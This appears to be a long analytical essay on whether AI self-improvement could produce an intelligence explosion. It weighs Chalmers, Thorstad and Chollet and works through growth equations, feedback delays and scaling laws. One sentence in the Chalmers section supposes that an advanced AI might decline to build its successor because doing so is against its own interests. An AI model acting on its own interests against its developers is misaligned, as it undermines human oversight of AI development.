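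The table shows three hypothetical cases in which every machine designs a better one. All three start from an ability of 100 and gain 10 points in the first generation. In the first column, each gain is half the previous one. In the second, gains shrink more slowly, to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first gain. In the third, every gain is 10 points.

| Generation | Gains halve | Gains shrink slowly | Gains stay constant |
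|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 115 | 120 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 118.3 | 130 |
| 4 | 118.8 | 120.8 | 140 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 129.3 | 200 |
| Limit | 120 | None | None |

If each gain is half the previous one, the total improvement is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which never exceeds 20. No machine ever reaches 121, even though each one designs a better one. Chalmers himself raised a version of this case, in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5% and then 2.5%. Compounded without end, those gains come to only about 21%.

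The middle column shows that diminishing returns do not always impose a ceiling. Its gains also shrink towards zero, but the total eventually passes every finite level, although reaching 200 takes more than 12,000 generations.

Even constant gains would not produce an explosion. If each generation takes a year and adds 10 points of ability, ability rises in a straight line. If each adds 10% instead, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time of about seven years. For progress to accelerate beyond that, the percentage gains have to grow or the generations have to get shorter, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect either. Chalmers suggested that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the brain. That is a reason to expect shorter generations than human researchers manage, but not by itself a reason to expect each generation to be shorter than the last.

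### The obstacles Chalmers allowed

Chalmers listed several ways an explosion might fail, and he did not claim to have a proof. One possibility is that intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it. He thought this unlikely, because evolution would have had to stop near the maximum by coincidence. Ord describes lower limits that this reply does not rule out. Neural networks, silicon chips, and systems trained on the data people can collect might each have a limit far below the best possible intelligence. An explosion could stop at one of these limits, perhaps well above human level but far below what physics allows.

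People might also be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, which Chalmers called a failure of takeoff. Programs already beat their programmers at chess and Go, so there is no general barrier to building a machine that outperforms its makers. However, skill at a game does not show that a machine can design better AI.

A subtler obstacle is that improvement in one ability may not bring improvement in others. Programming skill could grow explosively without a matching gain in the ability to solve scientific problems or make peace. Chalmers answered that a superb designer could still build other systems with the missing abilities. But Ord argues that, with current methods, even unlimited computing power might not produce good judgement where a computer cannot check the answers.

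Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be a decision not to continue. People might stop the research, or an AI+ might conclude that building its successor was against its own interests. Cadets and staff at West Point, with whom he discussed this, agreed that the US government would not block AI+ for fear that another country would build it first.

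### Thorstad's doubts about growth

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that machines may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only that their intelligence would then keep growing, at least exponentially, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this strong needs extraordinary evidence.

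Thorstad points out that Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis with a single comparison. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people as intelligent as Turing could not have designed a computer, and that Turing's machines could not design anything themselves. These objections succeed against the example. The last no longer applies to AI in general, because current models do part of the work of designing their successors, so researchers can now look for evidence of proportionality in the machines themselves.

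Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The research effort needed to keep up Moore's law grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He thinks replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

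The best reply accepts all of this but adds that AI progress can also expand the research workforce. In the models that Ord reviews, ideas get harder to find, but each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Growth accelerates if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example shows that this is possible. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times over the same period. If the chips had been doing the research, the supply of researchers would have grown far more than the effort required. The example doesn't show that an explosion will happen, because chips weren't doing the research and research needs more than labour, but it does show that diminishing returns cannot rule one out.

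Bottlenecks are a separate limit on acceleration. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to a similar point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He guessed that running AI researchers' minds a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of only 50, because experiments would hold them back, but noted that 50 is still a lot. The logic is sound, since even Thorstad's tenfold limit would fit ten years of progress into one. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against endless acceleration but much weaker against a burst of progress that people would struggle to follow.

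Something similar applies to his warning about projecting growth curves. A 1960 model, fitted to centuries of accelerating population growth, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The actual population that year was a little over eight billion, and growth has been slowing for decades. This is a reason to be cautious about extending a steep AI curve. But the population curve matched real growth for a long time before it failed, and an AI curve could do the same.

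Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power for chess and Go programs grew exponentially, but their ratings rose only linearly. Transistor counts grew 33 million times in fifty years, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Ord replies that the chess ratings rose linearly because of the scale used. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points on the standard scale multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The chess example is therefore not evidence of slow growth, but it isn't evidence of an explosion either, since neither ratings nor odds of winning measure how much better a program has become at designing programs. Ord's reply also doesn't address Thorstad's other examples of linear progress, such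 as weather forecasting.

### Chollet on surroundings and culture

François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, made a more radical objection in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence cannot grow inside a machine by itself, because it is always part of a larger system of body, surroundings and culture.

Part of his case was that no intelligence is truly general. Under the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. MIRI replied that the real world contains only a small, orderly part of those problems. For a coin of unknown bias that has landed *M* heads and *N* tails, an old rule due to Laplace puts the probability of heads next time at (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. The rule gains nothing on a fair coin, but it learns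 any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73%. A person is more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not limit how general a machine could be in the actual world.

Chollet's argument that individual ability depends on culture is harder to dismiss. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop normal human abilities, and a gifted person ten thousand years ago could not have invented much. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. If invention depends mostly on techne, a cleverer machine may be only a slightly better inventor. Chollet concluded that civilisation as a whole will create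 superhuman AI, and that a single AI, like a single person, could not build something more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is Go. People built up their knowledge of the game over centuries, and no human beginner could rediscover it alone. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky also cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. This suggests that large groups of people combine their intelligence poorly.

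But Go is an unusually favourable case, because its rules are fixed and a program can test a new idea by playing another game. Testing an idea about AI requires an experiment on scarce chips, and the result may be ambiguous. Language models offer better evidence, which supports both men. The models owe most of their ability to text that people wrote, as Chollet would expect. But developers can train a new model on that text in months, while each child has to learn from scratch, so the need for culture does not by itself make progress slow.

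Chollet also argued from history that science, companies and armies have always had feedback loops, yet progress roughly linearly because bottlenecks and counter-reactions arise. The MIRI reply cites the world economy, which has grown exponentially. That refutes the claim that real feedback loops never sustain exponential growth, but it doesn't show that the growth rate itself would rise. Yudkowsky also conceded that recent science had been roughly linear, which he blamed on human institutions. One of Chollet's examples was mathematics, which he saw advancing no faster than in 1920, but it sped up sharply in 2026. AI caused that speedup by working on mathematics, though, and it might find improving itself harder.

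### What is left to measure

Neither side has shown by argument alone that an explosion must happen or that it cannot. Chalmers came close to saying so when he wrote that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was disappointed none of his commentators had focused on it. The thesis is a claim about quantities, so testing it requires measuring how much more research a more capable model gets done, how much harder the next improvement is to find, and how long each generation takes.

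AI ability has no natural unit, so recent models of self-improvement track the computational efficiency of AI, which researchers can at least estimate. Ord warns that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. He considers them useful as a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

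After two generations, the first two columns of the table both stand at 115, although one series stops at 120 and the other never stops. As with infinite growth, no finite record can settle how the series ends. But a record can show whether each round of improvement is currently making the next one easier or harder, which is enough for companies and governments to tell whether progress is speeding up now.

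## When self-improvement accelerates and when it slows

Economists have long asked whether one round of improvement makes the next easier or harder, since every industry that depends on research faces this question. Recent work on AI self-improvement mostly starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives technological growth.

### Jones's equation with AI as the researcher

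In this equation, *A* is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency, and *L* is the amount of research labour:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast *A* rises, and δ sets how productive each researcher is. The other two Greek letters stand for the two things that slow research down.

The first is duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers who work at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures this loss. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

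The second is that ideas get harder to find, and β measures how quickly. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as *A* rises. If β is 0.4, each doubling of *A* takes about 32% longer than the one before. A field staffed only by people can therefore keep a steady growth rate only by hiring more of them. Jones thought something like this had happened in the whole economy, where better technology allowed the population to grow, and the larger population kept technology growing exponentially.

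AI changes the calculation because better AI is itself more research labour. Suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute available for it, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses that compute, so *L* = *C* × *A*. A method that halves the compute an AI researcher needs lets the same chips run two of them. Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

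d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*CA*)^λ × *A*^(1−β) = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds chips, everything in front of *A* is constant, and the outcome depends on the exponent of *A*, which is *p* = 1 + λ − β. When *p* is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. As *A* rises, the growth rate falls if *p* is below 1 and rises if *p* is above 1. Since *p* exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, self-improvement accelerates when the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

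Cunningham and colleagues get the same condition by adding up feedback loops. Existing technology affects further progress directly, with a strength of 1 − β, and through the AI labour it makes possible, with a strength of λ in this simple case. The condition is met if the two strengths add up to more than 1, even if neither does alone. The direct loop is too weak by itself, which is why older industries did not have runaway growth.

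In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson define the ratio *r* as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5. Keeping the growth rate steady through one doubling of *A* would then take about 1.6 times as much labour, but the doubling supplies twice as much, so progress speeds up.

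Forethought, a research group, illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and if the number of papers keeps rising by 50% with each doubling, efficiency would reach infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if the number of papers needed more than doubles each time.

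### Two cases worked through

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) derives how the doubling time changes. If research needs only labour, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The paper's version also includes compute for experiments, which weakens the effect of labour. The table applies the labour-only rule to two cases that both start with a six-month doubling.

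| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, *r* | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Power of *A*, *p* | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 6.9 months |
| 3rd doubling | 4.5 months | 7.9 months |
| 6th doubling | 3 months | 12 months |
| First 10 doublings together | 35 months | 10 years |
| First 20 doublings together | 43 months | 50 years |

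When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. The doubling times add up to 6 / (1 − 0.871), or about 46 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. The first 20 doublings, which multiply efficiency by a million, take 43 of those months, and the infinitely many that remain would have to happen in the last three.

If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. Efficiency still grows without limit, but only as the fifth power of time, so any exponential would eventually overtake it. If λ and β were equal, every doubling would take six months.

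A small difference in two hard-to-measure numbers therefore determines whether a millionfold gain takes under four years or fifty. Davidson and Houlden's central guess for *r* is 1.2, with a range from well below 1 to well above it.

Software progress can be fast at first even if it slows with each doubling. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold within a year.

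### How far to trust the equation

Its form comes from other industries. Forethought argues for using it on the grounds that many technologies, including transistors and solar panels, have improved by a roughly constant factor each time cumulative production doubled, and that AI efficiency and the number of AI researchers have both grown roughly exponentially. Eth and Davidson concede that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. Cunningham and colleagues let λ and β vary, so an acceleration in their models can be temporary.

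Substituting *C* × *A* for labour is more doubtful, because it assumes that enough copies of an AI could do any research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out the absurd implication that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT papers. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, its output per unit of compute on those tasks.

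This objection weakens predictions of an explosion driven by copies alone. It doesn't make an explosion unlikely overall, because it also implies that improving the quality of AI researchers could matter more than adding any number of copies, and the standard equation leaves out such improvements.

AI progress also depends on more than one research field. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several fields in which advances in one speed up research in the others, and higher economic output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so software research does not have to outweigh them alone. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of work elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. However, feedback through hardware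 and the wider economy is slow, while the equations behind such results usually assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In Jones's equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord showed in August 2026 that this follows from the equation's form, in which the speed of progress depends on *A* raised to a power. Other equations allow growth that is faster than any exponential but still finite at every date.

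His main example is d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*. The growth rate is log *A*, which rises with *A*, so progress accelerates forever. But log *A* grows only exponentially, so the number of digits in *A* roughly doubles in equal periods. If *A* goes from 10 to 100 in the first period, it reaches 10,000 after the second, 100 million after the third and 10 million billion after the fourth. These gains are enormous, but *A* never becomes infinite.

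If *A* grows at speed *f*(*A*), the time it takes to climb from its starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/*f*(*A*), which adds up the time needed for each small step. The integral is finite when *f*(*A*) is *A* raised to any power above 1, so *A* reaches infinity in a finite time, but it is infinite when *f*(*A*) is *A* × log *A*, because the speed does not rise quickly enough.

Such an equation could describe AI research if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others shared more results. Kurzweil suggested the same formula in 2003 because its growth does not reach infinity in finite time. Ord admits that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily push growth out of it. He would have treated this kind of growth as a footnote if he had not then examined how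 long the feedback takes.

### Feedback that takes time

In the equations so far, each improvement affects research instantly. In practice, someone has to find a better training method, use it to train a new AI model and put that model to work before the improvement can speed up further research. Ord compares this to a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. The noise seems to swell smoothly, but if the two were 30 metres apart, the sound would take about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, and the volume would rise in steps. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

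Growth in steps behaves differently from continuous growth. If *A* starts at 1 and follows the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If *A* instead gains *A*² once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every value is finite, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity. As long as each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time, no finite gain per round can make *A* reach infinity in a finite time.

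The only way to reach infinity is to fit infinitely many trips into a finite time, so the trips have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time, a term already used for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. His theorem is that growth in steps is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times have a finite sum.
2. The gains add up to more than any finite amount.

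Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. If the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite, so *A* does not become infinite in finite time, even if every generation multiplies it by an enormous factor. If the *n*th generation instead takes 1/*n*^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, the times add up to about 100.6 units. By then *A* would be infinite even if the gains were only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

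A singularity depends far more on how quickly the self-improvement loop speeds up than on how much each cycle achieves. Good instead emphasized machines designing ever better machines.

Two older models of an explosion pass Ord's test because they are about speed. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep doubling the speed of computers and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then half a year. The times 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … add up to four years, after which computing speed becomes infinite.

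Hans Moravec found that the total time can be finite even if speed does not double with each generation. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, and the first generation takes two years, the total is about 3.3 years. If the *n*th generation is only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite. Both models leave out the rising difficulty of making better chips and the time needed to build chip factories, so they show what a singularity would require but not that one is feasible.

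Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If a loop always takes six months and multiplies ability by 2, then by 4, then by 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half. It will shrink towards zero if the pattern continues, but ability cannot reach infinity in a finite time because each generation still takes six months. The doubling time also shrinks in the 46-month case above, which reaches infinity only because Jones's equation has no generation time.

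### How short the loop could get

Training is the most obvious delay. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten this. A method that doubles training efficiency can produce a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time, if the work can be spread over enough chips.

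Using some efficiency gains to shorten training slows an acceleration without reversing it. In the note's rough central case, where *r* is 1.5, the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of efficiency. Halving the training time takes one more doubling of efficiency, so the pace doubles after every six.

The delay matters more if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have a reason to shorten their training runs. In one of the note's spreadsheet examples, an explosion that would take five months without retraining takes ten months if training runs initially last 30 days, and 16 months if they initially last 100 days.

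These calculations still end in infinity because they set no minimum length for a training run. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that improve AI vary widely in length. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. An AI can repeat the fastest loops many times a day, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

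Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a separate model to show how strictly a delay limits the speed of self-improvement. The model has a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, which is the boost that a gain in AI ability gives to later research divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. The effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. For Jones's equation, the number is λ/β, the same as *r*.

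In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers or chips speed up progress only to a limit, and they don't change the reproduction number. If that number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of a small gain can at most double every six months, however much a company spends. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

Burtsev also found that companies can jointly sustain an acceleration that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose that each unit of improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 units of further improvement there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other company. If both improve by one unit, each improves by 1.1 units in the next cycle, so both accelerate. Measuring only one company's internal loop would miss this effect.

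### How an explosion would end

Ord expects the first limit on the acceleration to be the minimum time needed to produce each new generation of AI. He thinks it likely that people will do the research at first, with AI improving exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the time between generations falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, AI approaches some limit on its ability, and improvement slows.

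Suppose, using invented numbers, that every trip around the loop doubles efficiency, that the first trip takes a year, and that each later trip takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per trip, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. Now suppose that no trip can take less than three months. Growth speeds up for almost eight years, until efficiency is about 16,000 times its starting level. After that, efficiency grows sixteenfold every year. At the ten-year mark it is finite, but still about eight million times its starting level.

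The last phase of an explosion depends on which limit it reaches. Besides the limits of neural networks, silicon chips and training data, Ord lists limits on intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose a game stacked against it, and could not forecast a chaotic system far ahead. Resources are another limit, since an AI confined to the solar system would have the energy of only one star. An explosion could also stall much earlier because of a flaw in the AI that started it. Different explosions could therefore stop at very different levels, and the resulting AI would not necessarily be close to all-knowing.

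Jones's equation has no ceiling, so researchers have to add one. Davidson and Houlden do this by lowering *r* by the same amount after each doubling, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. In the case that starts at *r* = 1.5, with a ceiling 30 doublings away (about a billionfold), the doubling time falls from six months to about two and a half months after ten doublings. By then *r* has dropped to 1, and progress begins to slow. The 21st doubling takes about ten months.

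Davidson and Houlden simulated many combinations of such assumptions and put the chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60%, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years at about 20%. They start from AI that can already do all AI research, and they warn readers not to trust the exact figures. But the result fits the rest of the mathematics, which also allows a finite explosion to be very large.

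Burtsev's scenarios show which stage of AI progress feedback shortens most. He assumed that AI ability has a fixed limit, with human-level AI at 50% of that limit and superintelligence at 80%, and he set the feedback delay at half a year.

| Strength of feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
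| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to fall broadly within the range of recent expert surveys, and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback on his scale, so the years are not forecasts. The pattern is more informative. Even in the second row, where the reproduction number never exceeds 1, feedback brings human-level AI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by about 22. Gains accumulate, so feedback that hardly changes when human-level AI arrives can greatly shorten the time from then to superintelligence.

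### What exactly goes to infinity

Because AI ability has no natural unit, the choice of measure can decide whether progress seems to be exploding.

The claim that growth will reach infinity in finite time depends less on the choice of scale than does the claim that growth is faster than exponential. A logarithmic scale, like that of chess ratings, can make exponential growth look like a straight line, but if a quantity grows past every limit in finite time, so does its logarithm.

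The problem arises when one measure can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose an AI fails at 10% of a set of tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. Its success rate rises steadily from 90% to 100%. But the average number of tasks per failure starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten, when the AI stops making mistakes on those tasks. Its success rate rises by the same one percentage point in that last month as in every other.

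Physicists had this problem with black holes. In the first mathematical description of one, published in 1916, a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates, not from the black hole itself.

METR's time horizon has the same weakness, according to Ord. An infinite horizon would mean only that an AI could do tasks of any length like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability. It might still be unable to learn continually on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Other systems might do much harder work with less computing power. The horizon also measures the length of tasks, not the speed of work, so a rising horizon does not by itself mean that the loop is getting shorter. It remains useful for tracking progress on software tasks, but a forecast that it will become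 infinite in a particular year is not a forecast of unlimited intelligence.

Algorithmic efficiency can be similarly misleading. Cunningham and colleagues note that it could accelerate while capabilities do not, for example if capabilities had a hard ceiling.

### Reading the early signs

Suppose some measure of a company's AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Under Jones's equation, this acceleration would imply that the measure becomes infinite at a finite date. But Ord notes that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date. Compounded monthly, it would be about 310 times its starting value after one year and about 80 million times after two.

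Ord warns that measurements from a limited period cannot show which kind of growth is under way, because slow growth in one period can be offset by faster growth in another. In the example with a ceiling 30 doublings away, the first ten doublings take about 38 months, compared with 35 without a ceiling. No real measurement of AI progress is precise enough to detect that difference as it happens, even though one curve is about to slow down and the other is about to go to infinity. Near the boundary, a tiny change in the assumptions can also change the outcome, as the generation times of 1/*n* and 1/*n*^1.01 show.

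Ord still counts an estimate of *p* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and an estimate below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also consider whether the estimate is rising or falling, and how quickly and how far generation times can shrink. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. This seems sensible because companies know how long their training cycles take, while *p* has to be inferred from noisy data.

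The speed of progress is a poor substitute for these measurements. Burtsev points out that a company can progress quickly even with a reproduction number below 1 if it buys more chips or hires more people. A loop that has just passed 1 may also look like ordinary progress at first.

Ord's other warning is that ruling out a singularity would not make AI research safe or its pace manageable. Suppose AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up then stays constant. Growth that was exponential stays exponential, *p* need never exceed 1, and no quantity approaches infinity. Yet each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, and governments and safety researchers would have about five weeks to respond to developments that used to take a year.

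## What more computing power and data would achieve

Holding the number of chips constant shows whether better methods alone could drive an explosion. In practice, the leading companies buy more chips every year and train on more data, so their models would keep improving for a while even if nobody improved the methods. The effect of these extra inputs is one of the better-understood parts of AI, because companies have to predict it before committing months of chip time to a training run.

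### The Chinchilla formula

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the losses:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the word fragments a model trains on. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The second term is the extra error from using a finite model, and the third is the extra error from training on a finite amount of text.

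Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its name, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the second term is 0.083 and the third is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the second term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the third by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9. The loss falls to about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so this improvement requires 100 times the compute.

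| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss | Loss above 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 0.062 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.72 | 0.032 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. The loss keeps falling, but each halving removes half as much as the one before and takes a hundred times as much compute.

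Increasing only one input works much less well. According to the formula, even an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's text would have a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the second row of the table. Developers had been increasing model size too much relative to the amount of training text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but had trained on about a fifth as much text. The two took about the same computing power to train, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

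In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the original data from a chart in DeepMind's paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The formula they fitted instead was 1.817 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366. It has a higher floor, so less of the loss is removable, but the pattern is the same. In the worked example, the loss falls from about 1.97 to 1.89, and the removable part falls by a little more than half. Both formulas describe models trained with the methods and text of 2022, and a model trained with today's methods would follow a different curve.

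### From loss to ability

To calculate the loss, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 1.94 therefore means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−1.94), or about 14%. At a loss of 1.81, the probability is about 16%, so the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute looks small on this measure.

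But a large change in ability can barely affect the average loss over all tokens. If one token in a thousand is the decisive step in a piece of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by only about 0.002. Small gains in accuracy per step also make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without an error in 37% of attempts, compared with 90% for a model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time.

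The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his best evidence comes from a rival's models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists the figures, with abilities scored on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index:

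| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, yet the strongest scores 22 points higher than the weakest. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss (prediction error) of the four but still scored well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

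Kaplan concludes that a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, indicates only the least it can do. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve without a lower loss, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, capability scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as the scores of the best open models, with a range of 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

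### Steady gains for multiplying costs

Very roughly, training a model with ten times more compute raises its score on Epoch's index by about 15 points. Every five points correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the model could handle tasks about eight times as long. At 15 points per tenfold increase, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 corresponds to about a thirtyfold increase in compute.

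The rule fits the recent record fairly well. At recent growth rates for chips and efficiency, effective compute rises about tenfold a year, which under the rule should add about 15 points. Epoch AI scored the best model of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 144.6 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 158.6 about eleven months later. The agreement is partly luck, because both growth rates are uncertain and the rule doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

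Because of this relationship, scaling alone is not an intelligence explosion. A company that wants 15 more points every year has to multiply its effective compute by 10 every year. As long as investors or customers supply the money for reasons unrelated to AI speeding up its own development, exponentially growing inputs produce steady gains. If the inputs stop growing exponentially, the gains shrink. A company that added the same number of chips every year would need nine years to go from one year's worth of chips to ten, and another 90 to reach a hundred.

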